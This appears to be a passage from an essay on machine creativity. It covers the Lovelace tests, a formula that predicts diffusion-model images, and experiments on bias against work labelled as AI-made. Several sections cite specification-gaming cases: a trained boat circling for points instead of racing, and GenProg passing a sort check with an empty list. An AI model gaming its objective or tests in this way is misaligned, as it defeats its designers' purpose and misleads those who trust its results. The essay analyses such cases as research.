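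Their definition handles the spilled paint well, because someone who keeps stumbling around the studio will mostly make a mess. It also raises the question of which system has the ability. AlphaGo found strong moves in many different positions. The elbow gait is a fixed list of numbers that can produce only that gait, but the search behind it found some 13,000 different gaits. The trained boat repeats one trick, but its training procedure could find other tricks in other games. In the last two cases, any creativity belongs to the search or training procedure, not to what it produced.

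Pearson and colleagues support their position partly with the finding that the phrase "creative AI" became much more common in books from about 2017. They concede that some of these uses may be denials that AI is creative. The phrase is also a common label for software that makes pictures or music, so its frequency is weak evidence of what people believe.

We can also keep the intention requirement but lower the standard for meeting it. Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat a system as having goals whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. AlphaGo behaves as if it wants to win, and the boat behaves as if it wants points, so by this standard circling the lagoon achieves what the boat "intends". Move 37 and the circling boat both fail if intention must be conscious and both pass by Dennett's standard, so neither version of the requirement separates valid solutions from exploits.

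| Requirement for creativity | Move 37 | Elbow gait | Circling boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and effective by the written objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original and effective for the designers' purpose | Yes | Yes, if they only want movement without feet | No |
| Boden: new, surprising and valuable | Yes | Yes | Only if the score itself is valuable |
| Simonton: product of three factors | High | High | High for scoring, zero for racing |
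| Gaut, Paul and Stokes: agency or intention | No | No | No |
| Pearson and colleagues: ability | Yes | Yes, for the search | For the training procedure, if the score is valuable |

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that attempts to pass Turing's conversation test had turned into shallow tricks, and that the people who built the systems knew this. They proposed a test based on what the builder can explain. As *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) and *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) describe it, an artificial agent passes under three conditions:

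1. The agent produces some output.
2. The output results from a process that the agent could repeat, which, as Vice explains, excludes a hardware fluke.
3. The designer, or anyone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Thompson's tone discriminator seems a promising candidate, because even Thompson, who evolved the circuit, could not work out its timing. It works reliably on its own patch of silicon, so it is not a fluke caused by a passing fault. Whether it satisfies the third condition depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the evolutionary algorithm and the output is the circuit, Thompson can explain how the algorithm produced it by describing the search, but if the agent is the configured chip and the output is its response to a tone, he cannot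 fully explain that response.

On the second reading, the chip could stop passing the test without physically changing. When Thompson first examined the circuit, he could explain very little of what it did. His later work with Layzell explained most of it, except how the chip retains the length of a pulse. If a physicist explained that too, the chip would no longer pass. The test evidently measures how well the designer understands the chip, which is worth knowing for safety or repairs but is a strange basis for deciding whether the chip is creative.

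Changing "cannot explain" to "could never explain" removes this dependence on dates but creates another problem. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), by Mark Riedl, reports the criticism that no machine could then pass, because anyone able to build the agent could also explain its output with enough time. The criticism is too confident about Thompson's chip, which years of work did not fully explain, but it identifies a real problem. If passing requires output that no investigation could explain, no finding about how a machine works can ever count in its favour.

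In Riedl's own test, a person asks for a particular type of work and sets criteria for it in ordinary language, and the machine must produce something that meets them. Explanation plays no part in the test. Each evaluator keeps setting challenges until the machine fails, and its score is the average number it passes per evaluator. The empty place in the robot researchers' map was somewhat like such a challenge, though the search could not have understood a challenge stated in words.

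### Pictures that a formula predicts

The explanation of Thompson's chip is incomplete, but there is now a nearly complete explanation for some image generators. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) studies diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers train such a model by adding noise to real pictures and having a network learn which way to change each pixel to remove the noise.

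A network that learned this perfectly could not make new pictures. At every step it would calculate how likely the noisy image was to have come from each training picture, and move the pixels towards the likely ones. As the image got closer to one training picture, that picture would become more probable and the pull towards it stronger, so the process would always end in an exact copy.

Real diffusion models often produce new pictures, so Kamb and Ganguli looked for what stops them from learning the perfect solution. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, they identified two constraints:

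- **Locality.** What the network does to a pixel at each step depends only on a small patch around it.
- **Equivariance.** If the whole image shifts, the network's output shifts with it, so the network treats a patch in the same way wherever it appears.

They then derived a formula for the best possible result under these constraints. Each patch moves towards similar patches in the training pictures, and distant patches can follow different pictures. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) likewise describes the outcome as a kind of mosaic.

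A small example shows how locality produces something new. Suppose there are only two training pictures, each with two pixels, one all white (+1, +1) and the other all black (−1, −1). Suppose also that halfway through the process, the noisy image has the values 0.2 and −0.6, the added noise has a variance of 0.5, and the training values have shrunk to ±0.71. The probabilities then follow from the bell curve.

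| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Probability of white, judged from both pixels | 24% | 24% |
| Final colour without locality | black | black |
| Probability of white, judged from this pixel alone | 64% | 15% |
| Final colour with locality | white | black |

The perfect network returns the black training picture. The restricted one produces a white pixel beside a black one, a combination found in neither training picture. If each of 20 patches could come from either training picture independently, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible mosaics. In a real network the patches overlap, so neighbouring ones have to fit together, which rules out many combinations and makes the picture look coherent.

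Given the same starting noise, the formula predicts individual pictures, not just their general style. Kamb and Ganguli tested it on four standard collections of small images, after adjusting one setting, the patch size at each stage. For the best-matched networks, the median agreement (*r*²) was about 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to about 0.77 on one of these collections when the network also had attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. The theory also explains why diffusion models draw people with the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, the patches are too small to show how many limbs there are.

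The boat met its written objective but missed its purpose. A diffusion model does the reverse, making new pictures only because it falls short of its written objective. A machine that copied its training pictures would meet that objective better, which is a good reason not to judge effectiveness by the written objective when deciding whether something is creative.

The pictures fail the Lovelace Test because the formula explains them by the network's architecture and the data it learned from, both of which the third condition mentions. Kamb and Ganguli's explanation doesn't make the pictures any less new, but it lets us say more precisely what is new about them, which is mainly the arrangement of the patches. In Boden's terms, this creativity is combinational. The mechanism doesn't check whether the arrangement makes sense, as the extra limbs show.

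An explanation of how something was made can remove credit for creativity if it reveals copying or chance. Someone who copied a published proof did not originate it, and a person who had called a pattern of stones on a beach creative would probably take that back on learning that wind and waves had arranged it. An explanation that reveals only a mechanism is different, because human creativity presumably has mechanisms too. If explaining those mechanisms were enough to abolish creativity, people would stop being creative once psychology and neuroscience were complete. Turing noticed that people tend to find any method a machine could use "really rather base" once it is described.

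### Was the solution there all along?

A deflationary account of surprising solutions needs no theory of minds or agency:

1. A search can return only candidates that its search space contains.
2. The designer chose the space and the objective.
3. So the solution was available from the start, and the surprise shows only that the designer had overlooked part of the space.
4. Finding something that was already available is not creating it.

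The first premise is true by definition, and the second is true of most of the systems discussed so far. The fourth would also deny poets credit for their sonnets. A sonnet has about 600 characters, and 26 letters and a space can form about 10⁸⁵⁹ strings of that length. Ignoring punctuation, every sonnet of that length is one of those strings, so it was "available" before anyone wrote it. We still give the poet credit for finding it, because almost all the other strings are worthless and nobody could go through them one by one. Turing made a related point when he said that people underrate the work of drawing consequences from what they already know.

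The third premise is also wrong about two of the three cases. Go players knew about shoulder hits on the fifth line and had been trained to avoid them. The robot researchers had reserved a place for gaits without feet and expected it to stay empty. Both groups had considered the relevant part of the space and misjudged it. "Overlooked" is fair for the boat, because anyone who had compared the points available in the lagoon with those on the course could have predicted the circling.

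But the reply has a limit. Random typing can also produce something good, so a search deserves credit only to the extent that it does better than blind sampling. Thompson's algorithm tried only about 250,000 circuits, a tiny fraction of those possible, and it succeeded because selection could build on very slight improvements. By contrast, a single random edit could produce GenProg's empty list, so selection contributed almost nothing and the deflationary account of that result is nearly complete.

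## What makes people call a machine creative

People need to know how a search worked to decide whether it deserves credit for a solution. Most people who hear about a robot that walks on its elbows know only what it did and that a machine came up with it. Perceived creativity is the creativity that observers attribute to a system, whether or not it has any. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how creative something is, then examine what the ratings depend on.

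### Surprise, novelty and usefulness

In 2017 Selcuk Acar, Cyndi Burnett and John Cabra studied whether judgements of creative products depend on anything besides originality and value. Han, Forbes and Schaefer (2021) report in *An exploration of how creativity, functionality, and aesthetics are related in design* that Acar, Burnett and Cabra concluded that surprise matters less than novelty but more than usefulness.

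Han and colleagues then asked design experts to rate 45 designs. Creativity ratings rose strongly with novelty and surprise but had no significant relationship with usefulness. However, the ratings for creativity, novelty and surprise were so closely correlated that the experts seemed to treat all three as the same quality. That makes it hard to tell whether surprise adds anything beyond novelty.

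The usual way to find out is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely creativity (C) and surprise (S) would be related among designs of equal novelty (N):

(*r*CS − *r*CN × *r*NS) ÷ √((1 − *r*CN²) × (1 − *r*NS²))

Each *r* is an ordinary correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that creativity correlates 0.85 with surprise and 0.90 with novelty, and that novelty and surprise correlate 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation between surprise and creativity is then 0.04 ÷ 0.19 = 0.21. With 45 designs, the margin of error would put it between about −0.1 and 0.5. If novelty and surprise correlated 0.95 instead, the partial correlation would be −0.04. Surprise can therefore correlate strongly with creativity and still add nothing beyond novelty.

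People without design training also seem to care little about usefulness. Berni, Borgianni and Basso (2024), in *Creativity of products as meant by ordinary people*, surveyed 72 adult students about eight products, including an umbrella for couples and swimwear that removes pollution from the sea. The students rated each product from 0 to 5 on creativity and four other qualities. The table shows how those four were related to creativity, first separately and then in a model that included them all.

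| Rating | Correlation with creativity | Slope in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Cool | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Novel | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Useful | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Only the slopes for liking and novelty were statistically significant. The novelty slope of 0.32 means that products rated one point higher for novelty tended to be rated about a third of a point higher for creativity. In the model, each rating's slope could also depend on the other three ratings, so each slope strictly applies only to products that score zero on those three.

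If liking and novelty matter more than usefulness, that may help explain why people call the circling boat in CoastRunners creative. Circling is useless for winning a race, but it is new to them and makes a good story. However, the students did not rate surprise. Neither group of researchers changed what people expected before they saw a product, so the results show that surprise accompanies high creativity ratings, but not that it causes them.

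### Telling people that a machine made it

Researchers have much better evidence about the effect of knowing that a machine was involved. In a labelling experiment, they show everyone the same work but tell some people that a person made it and others that an AI did. If they assign the labels at random, they can attribute a difference in average ratings to the label.

*Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 people in total, in which participants found the same artwork less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labeled as AI-made. The effect was strongest among people who believe that only humans can be creative, according to *Beauty Is Human*, a review by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026).

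Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis of many such experiments, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), grouped the ratings by the kind of judgement they required.

| What people judged | Studies | Results | Average effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape and other visual features | 6 | 16 | small, negative |
| Meaning, skill and creativity | 26 | 49 | moderate, negative |
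| Beauty, liking and emotion | 27 | 94 | small, negative |

An AI label therefore seems to affect judgements of qualities such as creativity more than it affects enjoyment. However, the results varied considerably. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the bias was weaker among younger people, and weaker in galleries and laboratories than online. De Rooij also warns that many experiments presented the AI as an independent artist, whereas artists usually use it as a tool. Some of the negative reactions may be to the description of AI as an independent artist.

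Effect sizes need careful interpretation because researchers calculate them in different ways. In the first experiment of *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 images, half of them with an AI label. The label lowered the average rating by 0.18 points and the rating for skill by 0.30. The reported effect size for the average is *d* = 0.51, which seems large for such a small difference because this *d* is the average difference divided by how much the difference varied from person to person. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 70 per cent of people gave lower ratings to the images with an AI label.

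*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments on writing, with 16 experiments and 27,491 people. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, telling readers that AI had generated the writing lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, which would take a rating of 5 down to about 4.7. In one experiment, 1,342 people read a poem written by ChatGPT. Those who knew its source found it less creative than those who believed a poet had written it, but the label accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in their ratings.

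In *Know Your Author* (2026), 254 people read one of two short stories. Creativity ratings averaged 4.61 with an AI label, 4.76 with a human label and 4.46 with no label, and these differences were not significant (*p* = 0.427, η² = 0.007). A 6.2 per cent penalty would be about 0.3 points here. With about 80 readers per label, the margin of error was nearly half a point either way, so a penalty of that size could easily have gone undetected, and the result does not contradict the larger set of experiments.

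Language models can show the same bias more strongly. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) measured a bias towards writing labelled as human of 13.7 percentage points in people (*h* = 0.28) and 34.3 points in AI models (*h* = 0.70). Both people and models sometimes praised a stylistic feature under one label and criticised it under the other. Researchers who use language models to rate creativity should therefore hide the source from the models too.

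### Effort, process and apparent intention

People may apply this penalty partly because they think a machine makes less effort. In two of the experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers also judged how much effort had gone into the text. When the researchers controlled for these judgements, the AI label raised ratings instead of lowering them. But this does not prove that perceived effort caused the penalty, because a reader who dislikes a story may conclude that little effort went into it. The paper's abstract emphasises perceived authenticity instead.

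Seeing a work being made can also affect how people judge it. *Humans versus AI* describes an experiment by Rebecca Chamberlain and others in which people became less biased against machine art after watching videos of robots producing it. They may have changed their minds because they saw effort, or because they saw a physical body making marks. By contrast, Raj and colleagues found that describing the AI in more human terms, or as a collaborator, did not reliably reduce the penalty.

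In 2008 the computer scientist Simon Colton argued that people judge a program's creativity partly by how they think it works. He said that they look for three qualities:

- **Skill** is the ability to make the thing at all.
- **Appreciation** is the ability to tell good results from bad ones.
- **Imagination** is the ability to go beyond copying what already exists.

Colton compared these qualities to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. He pointed out that the programmer, the program and the audience can each contribute to all three. These points help explain mixed reactions to learned systems. GenProg had the skill to edit programs, but it could not recognize that a sorting program is worthless if it returns an empty list. The six-legged robot's search did compare gaits and keep the fastest of each kind, but its designers chose speed as the standard.

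Designers can also make a program appear to have intentions. At a 2013 exhibition, Colton's painting program, The Painting Fool, drew visitors' portraits. It derived a "mood" from the language of newspaper articles. Its programmers had written a rule that made it refuse to paint when the mood was bad enough, and a visitor might see the refusal as temperament. People's impressions of intention are therefore poor evidence of what a program can do.

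In 2022, Simone Natale and Leah Henrickson introduced the term "Lovelace effect" for situations in which users perceive a computer's behaviour as original and creative. The term describes how people respond to a machine, unlike Lovelace's objection, which was about what a machine can originate. They argue that creativity in this sense arises in the relationship between a user and a machine, so it depends on the setting and people's expectations as well as the output.

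Labelling experiments support the claim about perception, because a label changes the ratings without changing the work. They do not show that creativity exists only in the audience's response. Clothes and lighting can likewise change people's guesses about a stranger's age without changing the age itself. Someone who defines creativity as an ability can accept the Lovelace effect and still say that users are sometimes wrong about whether a machine is creative.

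### Audiences that did not know

If labelling work as machine-made lowers its ratings, people should judge it more fairly when the source is hidden. Lehman and colleagues describe a test of this with the Innovation Engine, an evolutionary algorithm. It evolves pictures towards many goals at once, such as looking like a beacon or a prison cell, and uses neural networks to judge them. Its developers entered some of the pictures in the University of Wyoming's 40th Annual Juried Student Exhibition to see if they could pass for quality art.

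The evolved entry was among the 35.5 per cent of submissions that the jury accepted and the 21.3 per cent that won awards. It hung in the university's art museum beside work by people, and visitors did not know that it had evolved. About three in five accepted works won an award, which makes this one less exceptional. It was also only one entry, and the researchers chose it from a large number of pictures, so in Colton's terms, people supplied some of the appreciation.

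People contributed even more to the evolved dance music released by J13 Records. In 1999 a group of musicians and developers approached Peter Bentley, a computer scientist who worked on evolutionary design. Their algorithm scored music by how closely it resembled a set of number-one dance hits. It produced eight-bar samples. A musician selected and combined the best ones, and the group had the result professionally produced.

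The group founded J13 Records in 2000 and signed a distribution contract with Universal Music. The contract required them to keep the source of the music secret, even from the distributors, because Universal's chief executive believed that nobody would want to buy computer-generated music. Lehman and colleagues report that some tracks did well in clubs, where people did not know how the music had been made.

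The dancers showed that they enjoyed the music, but nobody asked them whether it was creative. The algorithm's score also rewarded resemblance to existing hits, which is almost the opposite of originality. *Understanding and Creating Art with AI* (2021) notes that people have often called generative systems creative because their work passes for human art, but warns that this does not show the systems are creative.

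The chief executive's fear was plausible. Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, played all participants the same AI-generated audiovisual piece but told half of them that the artist was human. The other half, who knew the truth, thought the piece was lower in quality and less able to evoke emotion. A second experiment reproduced the result with an audio-only work. But concealment can work for a while. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, a supposed band called The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before its operators confirmed that AI had generated the music.

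People who like a machine's work will probably think a person made it. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures. AI had generated 26 of them, and the median participant got 60 per cent right. Among the 9,152 people who also named a favourite and judged its source, 76.6 per cent thought a human had made their favourite, compared with 54.6 per cent of the other participants judging the same pictures. The difference was similar whether a human or an AI had made the favourite.

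People chose their favourites after judging the sources, so they may have preferred pictures they believed humans had made. For this reason, Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who had written them. For each additional point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess a human author. Readers may have taken their enjoyment as a sign that a human wrote the poem, but they may also have wanted their two answers to be consistent.

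When an audience doesn't know that a machine was involved, a work's success can therefore show that the work is good without leading the audience to see the machine as creative. For example, the Lovelace effect doesn't occur in a club where nobody knows that a computer helped write the music.

### Testing engineering and game solutions

These labelling experiments all concern pictures, music or writing. The studies of product design come closer to problem solving, but they did not test how people react when they learn that a machine produced a design. The same penalty may not apply to an antenna or a Go move, because an antenna works equally well whoever designed it, while a poem's value may depend partly on the experience behind it.

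Individual cases give mixed evidence. Lee Sedol knew he was playing a program, yet Move 37 changed his mind about the program. But when Bentley proposed to evolve furniture in the 1990s, professional designers told him computers could not invent new designs, not even a table. He rewarded designs for having a flat top, standing upright under a load and being light enough to carry. The search produced several working tables, and someone built one that stayed in use for nearly two decades. Lehman and colleagues do not report whether the designers changed their minds.

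How experts judge a solution also depends on what they can compare it with. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025) analysed ratings by 72 people with formal training in science or engineering. Some were first shown example solutions with ratings. Those who saw no examples wrote more about how uncommon a solution was and used more comparative words such as "better", which suggests they relied on solutions they remembered.

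A direct test of surprise would keep the solution the same and change what people expect. Everyone would read that the elbow-walking robot's task is to move as fast as possible without using its feet, then watch the same video of it. Before the video, half would also read a comment from an engineer who expects the robot to succeed, and half would read one from an engineer who thinks the task is impossible. After the video, half of each group would read an explanation of how the gait works, while the others would read an equally long text about the robot's materials.

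| | No explanation of the gait | Explanation of the gait |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer expects success | A | B |
| Engineer thinks it impossible | C | D |

Before the video, participants would estimate the robot's chance of success, so the researchers could check whether the comments had changed their expectations. After reading the final text, participants would rate the gait's originality, usefulness and creativity, and separately the creativity of whoever or whatever devised it. If surprise raises perceived creativity, group C should rate creativity higher than group A does, even if both find the gait equally original and useful. If an explanation lowers perceived creativity by making the gait seem less surprising in hindsight, creativity ratings should fall more from C to D than from A to B.

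The engineer's doubts could also make the task seem harder, and people may reward difficulty instead of surprise. A fifth group could read that the task is extremely hard but that the robot has already managed it. They would expect success but still see it as an achievement. If their ratings matched group C's, difficulty would be the better explanation.

The researchers could also test the effect of a label by telling half of each group that an engineer designed the gait and the other half that a search found it. They would need to correct the false label afterwards. The small effects on writing suggest that they would also need a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two expectations, they would need about 780 people across the four groups. For the same chance of detecting an equally large difference between the two effects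 of explanation, they would need about 3,100.

Testing one gait would not be enough, because people might react to something peculiar to it. The experiment would also need antennas, algorithms and game moves, rated by people who understand them. For Go, the researchers could show experienced players an unfamiliar position and ask how likely a strong player is to choose a particular move. They could then reveal that the move wins, and show the line of play that explains why in some cases but not others.
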